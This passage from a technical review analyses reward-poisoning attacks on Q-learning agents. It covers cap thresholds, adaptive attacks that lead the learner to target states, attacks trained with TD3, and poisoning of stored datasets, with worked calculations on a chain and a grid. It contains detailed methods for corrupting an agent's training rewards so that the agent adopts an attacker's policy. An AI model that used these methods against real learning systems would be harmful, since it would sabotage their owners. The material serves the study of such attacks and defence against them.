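The values V and the inequalities are linear in the altered rewards, so an attacker who knows the environment can use standard optimization software to search for the smallest successful change. Huang and Zhu do not specify how to measure the size of a change. They note that the problem is convex if size means the square root of the summed squares, but a much harder combinatorial problem if it means the number of altered state-action pairs.

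Zhang and colleagues restate the problem as minimizing the largest change to any single reward. This minimum is the exact threshold for non-adaptive attacks, since some fixed rule works above it and none works below it. Rules that also use the next state cannot succeed below the threshold either, because Q-learning averages the rewards for each state and action.

Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the chain, but it is small enough to solve by hand. The most the attacker can do for the wall is to raise its reward to −0.1 + Δ on every hit. Hitting it forever is then worth (−0.1 + Δ)/0.1. The most the attacker can do against leaving is to subtract Δ from each of the four moves to the goal, which lowers the value of leaving to 0.3851 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)Δ. The attack works if

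(−0.1 + Δ)/0.1 > 0.3851 − 3.439Δ

Collecting terms gives 13.439Δ > 1.3851, so the cap Δ must exceed about 0.103. Moving right remains the best action in the other three states, so the result also holds for the full target policy.

On the chain, every fixed rule fails with a cap below 0.103, about fifteen times Δ2, and some fixed rules succeed with any cap above it. If any attack can succeed with a cap between 0.0069 and 0.103, it must be adaptive.

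The construction needs a cap of 0.132 because it balances the shifts in the Q-table rather than the changes to the rewards. When only the far end matters and the cap is at the threshold, the construction raises the reward for the wall by the full 0.132 but lowers the reward for leaving by only 0.069. If the attacker used the whole cap on both rewards and changed nothing else, the condition would become 11Δ > 1.3851, and a cap of 0.126 would be enough. Also lowering the rewards for the rest of the route to the goal reduces the required cap to 0.103.

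The exact threshold hardly depends on how far-sighted the learner is. Raising γ to 0.99 shrinks Δ2 to a fraction of its size, but a fixed rule still needs a cap of about 0.102. A far-sighted agent adds up the reward for repeatedly hitting the wall over so many steps that even a small remaining penalty makes the wall unattractive. The attacker therefore has to cancel the whole penalty of 0.1, which the impossibility threshold does not account for.

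Zhang and colleagues report that non-adaptive attacks were feasible in their simulations at a cap of 0.1, which does not fit the figure of 0.103. At a cap of 0.1, the calculation still puts moving right ahead by 0.041. They counted an attack as feasible if the number of rounds off target stayed far below the 100,000 steps of a run. This is a weaker criterion than a finite count over endless training, but the discrepancy remains unexplained.

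An attacker whose cap is well above the threshold may still prefer the construction, because it uses a larger cap to widen the margin between the target action and the next best. With a cap of 0.2, the margin at the far end is 0.072. The rule with the smallest changes stays the same whatever the cap and leaves almost no margin. Zhang and colleagues expect the wider margin to make the construction faster in most cases, but they do not prove it.

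### Changing rewards in only some states

Huang and Zhu apply their test to a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the agent can open or shut. The attacker wants the agent to shut the valve when the reservoir is full, which risks an overflow, and open it at the other two levels. The agent minimizes cost, so lower numbers are better.

Suppose the attacker sets the costs of the target actions to 3 at the full level, 2 at the middle level and 1 at the lowest level. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total discounted costs of following the target policy forever from those levels are 15, 7.14 and 5. By Huang and Zhu's condition, the attack succeeds as long as the costs of the other valve positions at those levels exceed 7.4, −2.34 and −0.66. Without a cap, the attacker can set costs that high, so the attack cannot fail.

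An attacker who can change costs only when the reservoir is full can also force this policy, whatever the true costs are at the other levels. The attacker only needs to assign very high costs to both valve positions at the full level, with a higher cost for opening the valve than for shutting it. The agent then opens the valve at lower levels to avoid filling the reservoir, and shuts it if the reservoir fills anyway.

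This does not work in every environment. Huang and Zhu give a sufficient condition that depends only on the discount factor and on how actions move the agent between states. The condition does not limit the size of the changes, so an attacker whose changes are capped may fail even where it holds.

### Poisoning stored data

Zhang and colleagues adapt their attack from a method that Ma and colleagues designed for stored data. The learner in Ma and colleagues' setting trains on a fixed file of records, without interacting with its environment. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The learner uses these records to estimate the average reward and the likely next states for every action, then calculates the best policy. The attacker sees the whole file and edits the rewards before the learner reads it.

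Ma and colleagues also define the budget differently, with no cap on any one edit. The attacker minimizes an overall measure of the edits, which can be the sum of their absolute sizes, the square root of their summed squares, or the largest edit. The attacker also chooses the margin by which target actions must beat the others. If the measure is the largest edit, the smallest value that achieves the attack is between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap to overturn, including the margin. These multipliers also appear in Δ2 and Δ3. For the sum of absolute sizes, the lower bound also grows with the number of records for the rarest state-action pair, and the upper bound grows with the length of the file.

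The best attack depends on whether the aim is to minimize the sum of the reward changes or the cap on each change. For a file with one record for each move on the chain, the attack with the smallest sum raises only the reward for hitting the wall, by just over 0.1385. The agent can collect this reward on every future step, so each unit added to it adds ten units of value. The rule with the smallest cap changes five rewards by 0.103 each, for a total of 0.515. The single edit is harder to catch with a range check because it sets the reward to about 0.039, well inside the normal range of −0.1 to 0.9.

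Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where the attacker's chosen route crosses two cells that each carry a penalty of 10. When they minimized the sum of the edits, the attack changed only one reward, raising it by 3.27 for one action in the final cell. The agent could collect this reward repeatedly, so it accepted both penalties to get there sooner. In another experiment, editing 10 of 400 rewards was enough to make the learner steer a simulated vehicle to a different destination.

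Huang and colleagues warn in their survey that the attacker's optimization problem becomes prohibitively large as the file grows. For learners that use a table, Ma and colleagues prove a lemma that at least one optimal attack changes all records of the same state and action by the same amount. This may avoid the problem, because the attacker needs to find only one number for each state-action pair, however long the file is.

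## Proofs about speed when the attacker watches the learner

With a high enough cap, a fixed attack rule eventually forces the target policy, but this can be very slow. The rule cannot change an entry in the Q-table until the learner tries that action in that state, and the learner may take thousands of steps to do so. An attacker who watches the table knows which entries still need changing and can use rewards to lead the learner to them.

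### How long the learner takes to try everything

The covering time, written L, is the number of steps a learner needs, from any starting point, to try every action in every state. Zhang and colleagues estimate it for the five-state chain by calculating how long a learner that usually moves right takes to reach the far end. Every episode starts next to the goal. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, this learner moves left on one step in twenty.

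From the state next to the goal, a right move ends the episode and puts the learner back where it was. It therefore needs 20 steps on average to get one state further left. From the next state, let x be the average number of steps to get one further left. The learner takes one step, and with probability 0.95 that step goes right, so it has to spend 20 steps returning and then start again:

x = 1 + 0.95 × (20 + x), which gives x = 400

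The same equation with 400 in place of 20 gives 7,620 steps for the last stretch. The total is 20 + 400 + 7,620 = 8,040 steps. (Zhang and colleagues also print a closed-form solution, but it gives about 442 for these numbers and so does not solve their own equations.)

Each extra state multiplies the time the learner takes to travel left by about 19, because it is 19 times as likely to move right as left. If those odds were reversed, the same journey would take about one step per state.

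| States in the chain, including the goal | Average steps to the far end if the learner prefers right | If it prefers left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 420 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8,040 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 152,840 | 4.4 |
| 12 | about 7 trillion | 11 |

More random exploration shortens the wait, from 8,040 steps to 1,020 on the five-state chain when ε is raised to 0.2. But one arrival may not be enough, since the learner may have to try each move at the far end more than once. At the lower ε, each time it leaves by moving right, it takes another 7,620 steps on average to return.

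The chain is a mild case of a known weakness of ε-greedy exploration. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a more severe case, called a combination lock. In the first half of each episode, the learner must choose one particular action at every step, and a single wrong choice keeps it from reaching the only rewarding state until the episode ends. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero until the learner happens to make every choice correctly. With two actions, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024 per episode for ten choices and about 1 in 10^15 for fifty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the combination lock, where the loss grows exponentially with the length of an episode, with single-state problems, where ε-greedy exploration only learns at a slower rate than the best methods.

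The slowness therefore comes from the way the learner explores. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* also proves that Q-learning finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if it adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. A fixed attack rule might work much faster on such a learner. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because a nearly optimal policy can still be wrong in states that the learner rarely visits, and the attacker may care about those states.

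### From covering time to a bound on the attack

The fifth power in Zhang and colleagues' bound for their fixed rule, which is of order L^5 rounds off target, comes from Even-Dar and Mansour's convergence result. For learning rates of the form 1/(1 + t)^ω, the table comes close to its limit, except with probability p, after a number of steps of order

L^(3 + 1/ω) × (ln 1/p)^(1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω))

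With ω just above one half, the first term is about L^5 and the second about L^2. Zhang and colleagues chose this ω for simplicity, but an ω of about 0.77 balances the two terms and lowers the overall exponent of L to about 4.3.

Even so, the bound is very loose. For L = 8,040, L^5 is about 3 × 10^19, while the fixed rule needed about 9,400 rounds in simulation. In *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove a bound for ordinary Q-learning that grows in proportion to L, apart from logarithms, if the learning rate is a suitably small constant. The learning rate matters a lot. In their comparison of earlier results, Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for a rate of 1/t grows like L^(1/(1 − γ)), which is L^10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

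The bound of Li and colleagues assumes that a fixed policy chooses the actions, but an ε-greedy learner changes its policy as its table changes, so the bound does not transfer directly to the attack. It does suggest that the fifth power comes from the method of proof. A smaller exponent would not remove the main problem, that L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Changing the order of actions in one update

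The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues combines a rule for the size of each change with a plan for leading the learner around. The rule, which they call the greedy attack, starts by working out what the entry for the current action would become after an ordinary update. If the attacker wants this action, it adds just enough reward to lift the entry above all unwanted ones by a small margin η:

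δ = (highest unwanted entry − entry after an ordinary update + η) / α

If the entry would be high enough anyway, the attacker changes nothing. For an unwanted action, it subtracts just enough to push the entry below the highest wanted one. (The paper's formula for this second case has the wrong sign on η, which would leave the unwanted action slightly ahead.)

Suppose the learner on the chain already has the true Q-table and moves right from the far end. An ordinary update would leave the entry for that move at 0.3851, while the entry for hitting the wall is 0.2466. With a learning rate of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the attacker must change the reward by (0.2466 − 0.3851 − 0.01)/0.9 = −0.165. After this single update, the learner prefers hitting the wall. If a later update would reverse that preference, the attacker changes the reward again.

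Dividing by α is necessary because an update passes on only a fraction α of any change to the reward. If the learning rate were 0.01, the same reversal would need a change of almost 15. A slow learner is therefore harder to attack this way, unless the attacker spreads the change over several visits.

In a state with more than two actions, the attacker may have to push several unwanted actions down one after another. Zhang and colleagues show that this takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits to the state on average, where |A| is the number of actions.

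### Leading the learner to the target states

Greedy changes alone don't make an attack fast. Suppose the attacker uses them to teach the target policy from the first step. On the chain, that policy is to move right in the three states nearest the goal, so the attacker teaches the learner to walk away from the far end. The learner then reaches the far end only through random moves, which takes the same 8,040 steps as before, so the attacker gains almost nothing from watching the table. If the learner makes no random moves, it may never reach the far end, and the attack is infeasible.

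The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this by teaching a series of temporary policies, each of which leads the learner to one target state. While the attacker is working on a given state, the temporary policy has three parts:

- In that state, it prescribes the target action.
- In target states that the attacker has already dealt with, it also prescribes the target action.
- Everywhere else, it prescribes the quickest route to the state the attacker is working on.

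At every step, the attacker finds the first target state on its list where the table is wrong and makes the greedy change for that state's temporary policy. When the table is right in every target state, the attacker keeps making greedy changes to protect the target policy.

The list orders the target states from the farthest from the start to the nearest. On the chain, the attacker first teaches "left" in the three states nearest the goal, so that the learner walks to the far end in about three steps. It then teaches the learner to prefer the wall. Next, the attacker changes "left" to "right" in the state beside the far end, which the learner can still reach because it goes left in the two states nearest the start. The attacker then works back towards the goal until every state has its target action.

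If the attacker began with the state beside the far end, the learner would then choose "right" in that state and could get past it only by a random move to the left. The farthest-first order prevents this because the shortest route to a nearer state never runs through a more distant one.

Finished states can still delay the learner in another way. Once the learner prefers the wall, it stays at the far end until it randomly moves right, which takes 20 steps on average, or the episode reaches its maximum length.

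### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the rounds off target under the Fast Adaptive Attack, provided the cap never forces the attacker to make a smaller change than it wants. With k target states, |S| states in total and episodes of at most H steps, the number is at most

k × |S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) × (|A|/ε)^k × D

The first term is the time spent teaching the temporary policies. For each of the k policies, an average of at most |S||A|/(1 − ε) episodes contain a state where the learner still prefers the wrong action, and each of these episodes wastes at most H steps.

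The second term is the time spent travelling. D, which the paper calls the ε-diameter, is the average number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the learner prefers the best route but still makes random moves. A finished target state on the way may send the learner in the wrong direction. To continue, the learner must pick a particular action at random, which has probability ε/|A|, so each finished state can multiply the travel time by |A|/ε. The remaining factor, |A|/(1 − ε), allows for repeated visits to each target state.

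In a grid world, even a learner that moves entirely at random gets from any cell to any other in time of order |S|². If H is at most proportional to |S|, the bound is then polynomial in the number of states as long as k grows no faster than log |S|. The bound can still be very large. With four actions and ε at 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the travel term by 40, so five target states multiply it by about 100 million.

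The proof doesn't use the farthest-first order, so the bound holds for any order and is loose for a good one. The bound also goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, because a learner that makes no random moves can get stuck if the order is bad.

The chain, the paper's example, does not meet the condition on k. Its target policy covers every ordinary state, so k grows with the length of the chain. The travel term then grows by a factor of 20 per state, slightly more than the factor of 19 for the wait under a fixed rule. Theorem 5 therefore does not show that the adaptive attack is faster on the chain, although it was much faster in simulation.

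### The cap that speed requires

Theorem 5 defines a fourth threshold, Δ4, the cap above which the Fast Adaptive Attack never has to limit its changes to the reward. Unlike the other three, it has no formula. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on the chain and found Δ4 = 1.

The attacker uses most of this to hide the goal from the learner. Suppose a learner with a table of zeros starts next to the goal and moves right. The reward of 0.9 would set the entry for that move to 0.81. The attacker wants the learner to go left, and the entry for moving left is still zero, so the attacker must subtract slightly more than 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 from the reward.

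The figure also depends on the learning rate of 0.9. With a rate of 1/t, a greedy change at step 1,000 has to be a thousand times the shift the attacker wants in the table. Random moves can delay the learner's first visit to a target state for any length of time, so with this rate no single cap is certain to be large enough. The theorem is easiest to apply to learners with a constant rate.

### When every state is a target

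*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by four of the same researchers, removes the restriction to a few target states. It studies a teacher who wants a learner to adopt a policy as quickly as possible. A teacher who sees the Q-table and controls only the rewards is mathematically an adaptive attacker without a cap. Their goals differ only in that the teacher can end training as soon as the learner has the policy, while an attacker has to maintain it.

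Their method draws a tree of shortest routes from the start to every state. It then teaches the states in an order that completes everything further along a branch before the state that leads to it. The learner never needs to pass through a finished state, and successive routes overlap so much that the teacher has to teach each step of the tree only once. The expected number of steps is at most of order

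|S||A|H × (1 / (p(1 − ε)))^d

Here d is the number of moves from the start to the most distant state, p is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and ε is the probability of an action other than the preferred one. On the chain, this ε is 0.05 and p is 1. With the constants from the proof, the bound is about 8H for five states and 35H for twelve. If episodes last at most 100 steps, these bounds are about 800 and 3,500 steps, whereas a learner that prefers to move right would take trillions of steps to reach the end of the longer chain.

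The exponent d means that watching the learner does not always make an attack fast. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues construct environments in which every teacher who controls only rewards needs nearly as long as the bound allows. The learner must walk down a corridor where any wrong move spoils the rest of the episode, and the teacher can't prevent random moves. With 50 states in the corridor and a 10 percent chance of a wrong move at each, the learner gets through once in about 194 attempts. If the correct action also works only half the time, the learner gets through once in about 2 × 10^17 attempts. Attacks that follow a fixed rule are slow there too, because a teacher who sees the table could follow the same rule.

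An attack that follows a fixed rule may therefore depend on random moves to bring the learner to a distant state, but those moves disrupt an adaptive attacker who is leading the learner along a route.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the fastest way to teach a learner is at least as hard as a version of the travelling salesman problem. This holds even when the teacher sees everything and can choose among the possible next states, so such a teacher may be unable to find the fastest way. They leave open how long teaching takes when rewards must stay within a range, which is difficult because a single reward may then be too small to change how the learner ranks its actions.

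### Whether fixed rules need exponential time

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but their theorem does not prove this. It gives an upper bound on the number of steps one fixed rule needs, which cannot establish that every fixed rule is slow. The claim rests on the calculation for the chain and on simulations in which the best fixed rules found by a search slowed down roughly exponentially as the chain grew.

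The calculation for the chain depends on the target policy. If the attacker cares only about the far end, a fixed rule can add 1 to the reward for every left move, including wall hits, and subtract 1 from the reward for every right move. Suppose the learner starts with a table of zeros, breaks every tie by moving right and makes no random moves. It reaches the far end on its eighth step, and its table meets the target from the ninth step on. The attacker never has to look at the table, because the rewards that lead the learner to the far end can stay in place.

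The full target policy is harder because the learner has to walk left to reach the far end but must end up preferring to walk right. A fixed rule cannot teach one and then the other on purpose, but it can exploit the learner's starting table. Consider a rule with a cap of 2:

| Move | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, into the goal | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Right, from the two middle states | −0.1 | −0.1 |
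| Right, from the far end | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Left, from any state | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The target policy is the best policy for these rewards. Hitting the wall forever is worth −2, compared with −3.07 for leaving, and moving right is better by at least 0.08 in the other three states. But every reward is negative, so an action the learner has never tried looks better than one it has tried. The learner described above again reaches the far end on its eighth step. Its table takes longer to settle, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare run of random moves to the left.

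These two rules show that a fixed rule can succeed before the covering time that Zhang and colleagues calculate, which assumes a learner that already prefers to move right. Both examples start with a table of zeros, and a learner whose table starts with very low entries for left moves could still take a long time to try them. The adaptive attack can handle any starting table, provided its cap is high enough. There may well be environments in which every fixed rule takes exponentially longer than the best adaptive attack, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove this.

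### Whether watching the learner lowers the cap

On the chain, fixed rules need a cap of about 0.103 on the size of changes, and the following calculation shows that adaptive attacks, which respond to the table, need the same cap.

Suppose an attack with cap Δ is feasible. The rounds off target are then finite, so from some step onwards the table always ranks hitting the wall above leaving. The value of the far end is now the entry for the wall itself. Each wall hit moves this entry towards the altered reward plus 0.9 times the same entry, and the altered reward is at most −0.1 + Δ. However the attacker varies its changes, the entry cannot stay above

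(−0.1 + Δ)/0.1

By the boundedness proof, the entry for leaving never falls below the matching entry of the imaginary learner that always receives the true reward minus Δ. That learner can still walk to the goal, so its entry for leaving settles at 0.3851 − 3.439Δ or higher, the same figure as in the calculation for fixed rules. The wall's entry can stay higher only if its maximum possible value is at least this large, which again requires a cap of at least about 0.103. Below that cap, no attack on this target is feasible, whatever the attacker can see. The argument requires that the learner keeps exploring and that episodes end only at the goal. It also holds for the constant learning rate of 0.9.

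This settles the range between 0.0069 and 0.103, which the general theorems leave open. An adaptive attacker's advantage on the chain is speed, and the Fast Adaptive Attack needs a cap about ten times the minimum to reach the speed its theorem guarantees.

The calculation also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' report that adaptive attacks were feasible at a cap of 0.1. The length of their runs may explain the conflict. A learner that prefers to move right elsewhere returns to the far end only about once every 8,000 steps, or about a dozen times in a run of 100,000. A ranking that the attacker cannot maintain forever could therefore last for much of the run.

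The proof uses two features of the chain. Hitting the wall returns the learner to the same state, so the value of doing it forever depends on a single reward. The attacker can also lower the reward for every right move, which makes leaving the far end less attractive without upsetting the target policy in the other states. In another environment, an attacker might want a state to look valuable when the learner arrives from one neighbour and worthless when it arrives from another. A fixed rule can give that state only one value, while an adaptive attacker could alternate between the two. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether alternating would let an attack succeed with a lower cap.

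## Simulations on chains and grids

Zhang and colleagues simulated their attacks on chains of 3 to 12 states and on a 10 × 10 grid. Adaptive attacks forced the target policy much faster than fixed rules did when the cap was high, but no faster at the lowest cap in the study.

All of these simulations used the same learner, with a Q-table that started at zero, an exploration rate ε of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a constant learning rate of 0.9. On the five-state chain, Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps each and averaged the number of rounds the learner spent off target.

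| Attack on the five-state chain | Cap | Average rounds off target |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed fixed rule | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack with learned refinements | 1 | 13 |

The figure for the fixed rule, about 9,400 steps, is close to the 8,040 steps that a learner preferring right needs on average to reach the far end. Stopping the runs at 100,000 steps can hardly have lowered this figure, because a wait with that average rarely lasts ten times as long.

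The fixed rule spent 310 times as many rounds off target as the Fast Adaptive Attack, but its cap was a fifth as high, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much an attacker gains by watching the Q-table.

Any attack on this chain needs at least four rounds, because the target requires a strict preference in each of the four ordinary states, the table starts with ties everywhere, and each step updates only one state. The refined attack came within a factor of about three of that minimum.

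The starting ties also make the results harder to reproduce, because Zhang and colleagues do not say how the learner breaks them. If it always chose left, it would walk to the far end in its first three steps even without an attack. The 9,430 rounds under the fixed rule suggest that the learner usually did not break ties this way.

*Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021), a dissertation by the study's first author, reprints the simulations with the same numbers of runs, so it is not an independent replication.

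### Learning an attack by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues designed the fixed rule and the Fast Adaptive Attack so that they could prove theorems about them, and neither is necessarily the best attack for a given cap. To look for better attacks, they treated attacking as a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker is the agent and the victim is part of the environment.

At each step, the attacker observes the victim's state, its action, the next state, the true reward and the whole Q-table. The attacker's action is to add δ, any number between −Δ and Δ, to the reward. The victim then updates the Q-table with the altered reward and takes its next step.

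The attacker wants to minimize the rounds off target, but that count is a poor signal to learn from. A table that misses the target narrowly in one state counts the same as a table that is wrong everywhere, so the attacker gets no credit for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth loss. For each target state, they calculate

highest unwanted entry − highest wanted entry + η

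They set negative results to zero and add up the rest. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the victim on the chain has the true Q-table. In the three states nearest the goal, the Q-value of moving right is higher by far more than 0.01, so these states add nothing to the loss. At the far end, the attacker wants the victim to move into the wall, but the Q-value of moving right is higher by 0.1385, so the loss is 0.1485. If the attacker raises the Q-value of moving into the wall by 0.1, the loss drops to 0.0485, although the table still doesn't meet the target.

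The smooth loss can also be a poor measure of the attacker's progress. A table of zeros has a loss of 0.04, much lower than the true table's, although each counts as one round off target. The loss also rises before it falls when the attacker leads the victim to the far end, because the attacker must first teach "left" in three states where it eventually wants "right".

To minimize this loss, Zhang and colleagues used TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. It trains one neural network, the actor, to choose δ from the attacker's observation, and two others, the critics, to estimate the long-run result of each choice. The actor learns to choose changes with favorable estimates. TD3 trains the critics on the less favorable of their two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate how good a choice is. It updates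 the actor once for every two updates of the critics, so that the estimates can settle between actor updates. During training, it also adds random noise to δ to discover changes the actor would not have chosen.

Zhang and colleagues trained each attack for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or five million steps in total. They evaluated it after every ten episodes and kept the best version. This training requires a good simulator of the victim and its environment, which fits their assumption that the attacker knows both. An attacker who had to train on the real victim would need far more steps than the finished attack saves.

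They trained three kinds of attack in this way:

- an adaptive attack that TD3 learned from scratch
- a refined version of the Fast Adaptive Attack, in which TD3 learned a further change to add to the one that the original attack chose
- a fixed rule, for which TD3 saw only the victim's state, action and next state

The refined attack took an average of 13 rounds on the chain, compared with 30.4 for the original. The original probably spends much of its time waiting about 20 steps for a random move to take the victim away from the wall. The refined attack's average is too short to include much of that wait.

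Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the refined attack differs, but a faster method exists. When the victim moves left from one of the three states nearest the goal, the attacker can push the entry for that move below zero, so the victim then prefers "right" in that state, although it has already gone left. If this happens in all three states and the victim then hits the wall, the attacker can finish in the minimum of four steps.

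The refined attack may also have had a larger budget. The victim receives the true reward plus both changes, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they capped the sum of the two changes. If they capped each change separately, the total change could have reached 2 when the cap was 1.

Zhang gives another example in which planning ahead beats a greedy method. A teacher supplies training data to a learner that fits a linear model by gradient descent. On three tasks, a greedy teacher needed 219, 241 and 310 steps to reach the desired model, while a teacher using optimal control needed 151, 153 and 259.

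### Comparing attacks with the same cap

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the five-state chain under the same caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The fixed rules that TD3 found improved only slightly as the cap rose, and even at a cap of 1 they left the learner off target for many rounds. The adaptive attacks were very fast at a cap of 1 but slowed sharply as the cap fell. At 0.1, they did no better than the fixed rules.

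Both kinds of attacker had the same cap of 1, so the adaptive attacker's advantage comes from watching the victim. It also depends on the cap being larger than any reward on the chain.

Adaptive attacks may lose their speed because a weak attacker can't hide the goal from the victim. The table below shows the lowest entry the attacker can leave for the first move into the goal and the highest entry it can give the first left move from the same state. The table assumes the victim has learned nothing about the other states.

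| Cap | Lowest entry for moving into the goal | Highest entry for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

At a cap of 1, the attacker can make the goal look worse than a move the victim has never tried. At a cap of 0.1, the victim prefers the goal after reaching it once, and the attacker has to wait for random moves to the left, like an attacker using a fixed rule. The table describes only the start of training because later updates change these entries, but whether an attack takes a dozen steps or thousands depends on this early stage.

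The learning rate of 0.9 also favours an adaptive attacker, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these simulations with a slower learner.

### Longer chains

Zhang and colleagues then varied the length of the chain, using 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states and a cap of 2. The number of rounds off target grew in proportion to the number of states under both the Fast Adaptive Attack and its refined version, and roughly exponentially under the fixed rules that TD3 found.

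The adaptive attacks were much faster than the theory guarantees. For the five-state chain, the bound in Theorem 5 is more than a million rounds, while the attack took about 30 at a cap of 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a better proof could lower the bound. Growth in attack time in proportion to the number of states is also the slowest possible on these chains, because an attack has to change at least one entry in every ordinary state.

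The result for fixed rules is weaker evidence because it depends on how well TD3 searched. Its training episodes lasted only 1,000 steps, and it used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the weight of a loss 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004. Training therefore barely favored a rule that would succeed after 5,000 steps over one that would succeed after 50,000.

If these runs lasted 100,000 steps like the others, the growth must also have been slower than the factor of about 19 per added state that the covering-time calculation gives. An attack could then spend at most 100,000 rounds off target. Even if the number of off-target rounds rose from the minimum of 2 with three states to 100,000 with twelve, steady exponential growth would multiply it by only about 3.3 per added state.

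Fixed rules can succeed in less than the covering time if they use the victim's starting table, as the rule with a cap of 2 in the previous section does. The simulations thus support a large speed advantage for adaptive attacks on chains, but not the rate at which the covering time grows.

### Leading the learner around a grid

The remaining simulations compared only adaptive attacks, so they don't show whether a fixed rule would have been slower on the grid. They covered the 6-state chain, the 12-state chain and two target policies on the 10 × 10 grid, with 20 runs each. Zhang and colleagues tracked how many target states had the right action at each step, which shows partial as well as complete success.

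The attack that TD3 learned from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of the four tests. It succeeded only in target states that the victim visited often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3 explored too little. It explores by adding random noise to individual reward changes, which rarely produces the long series of changes needed to lead the victim to a distant state. When TD3 started from the Fast Adaptive Attack, the victim already reached every target state, so TD3 only had to refine the attack.

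Zhang and colleagues link the failure to the target states being few and far apart. This explanation fits the grid but not the chains, where every ordinary state is a target. On the chains, the smooth loss may have contributed, since it penalizes the attacker for teaching "left" on the way to the far end.

On the grid, each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. In both target policies, the target cells form a trail in which the target action in each cell leads to the next. Once an attacker brings the victim to the start of the trail, the target actions can therefore take it through the remaining cells.

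The Fast Adaptive Attack always begins with the target state farthest from the victim's starting point. On this grid, that state is the top-left cell. In the first target policy, the trail starts at that cell, and the attack was efficient enough that TD3 could hardly improve it. The second policy adds cells that put the top-left cell in the middle of the trail. For this policy, the attack took about 1,000 steps to force the whole policy, while the version refined by TD3 took about 500.

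The farthest-first order does not account for where the target actions lead. An attacker who planned the route around those actions could save time without a higher cap.

### Attacks with a cap of 0.1

Zhang and colleagues classed every attack in the comparison of caps as feasible. They concluded that attacks can succeed below the thresholds, which are 0.132 for the constructed fixed rule and 1 for the Fast Adaptive Attack. The calculated limit of about 0.103 for the chain is consistent with that conclusion, but it rules out every attack with a cap of 0.1, fixed or adaptive.

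An attack with a cap of 0.1 narrowly fails. If the attacker uses the full cap to make leaving the far end less attractive and the wall more attractive, the entry for leaving settles at 0.0412. The entry for the wall settles at 0.9 times that, or 0.0371, because hitting the wall once then delays the agent by only one step and has no other downside. The difference is only 0.004, so a small departure from the calculation's assumptions could reverse the order.

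The length of the runs is one possible explanation. The learner returns to the far end so rarely that a temporary preference for the wall could count as success for thousands of steps.

However, that preference fades while the learner is at the wall. With a cap of 0.1, the attacker can raise the reward for a wall hit only to zero, and each hit then shrinks the entry by 9 percent. Only 15 percent of the entry is left after 20 hits, which is about as many as the learner makes before a random move takes it away. An adaptive attacker could try to rebuild the preference, but a fixed rule could not once the values of the other states had settled. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that fixed rules also succeeded at this cap, so the length of the runs seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

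Episode cut-offs could change the limit itself. The calculation assumes that an episode ends only at the goal, but the theory of the Fast Adaptive Attack also allows for a maximum episode length. Its pseudocode drops the value of the next state from the update when an episode ends. If a cut-off counts as an ending, a learner that runs out of time before reaching the goal is penalized for its moves without receiving the final reward, which makes leaving the far end less valuable.

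A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every step has the same chance c of ending the episode, which has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1 − c. With g = 0.9 × (1 − c), and with the attacker subtracting 0.1 from each reward on the way to the goal, leaving the far end is worth

−0.2 − 0.2g − 0.2g² + 0.8g³

This is negative if c is more than about 3.5 percent, or one step in 29. Hitting the wall forever for a reward of zero is worth zero for any c, so a cap of 0.1 would then be enough. A fixed time limit would not have exactly the same effect as this random one, and Zhang and colleagues do not give the maximum episode length for these runs.

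Longer runs with the same settings could test both explanations. The number of rounds off target plateaus in longer runs if the attack is feasible and keeps growing if it is not. Repeating the runs with no time limit on episodes would then show whether the cut-offs were responsible.

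## Proofs about the total amount of poisoning

The thresholds so far are caps on the size of each change to a reward. Other proofs show how fast the total perturbation must grow as training gets longer.

### Bandits

A bandit is a learning problem with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.9 and another gives 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to pick the second. Adding 0.5 to every reward for the second action would work, but the learner would soon choose that action almost every time, so the attacker would have to add a total of about 50 million over 100 million rounds.

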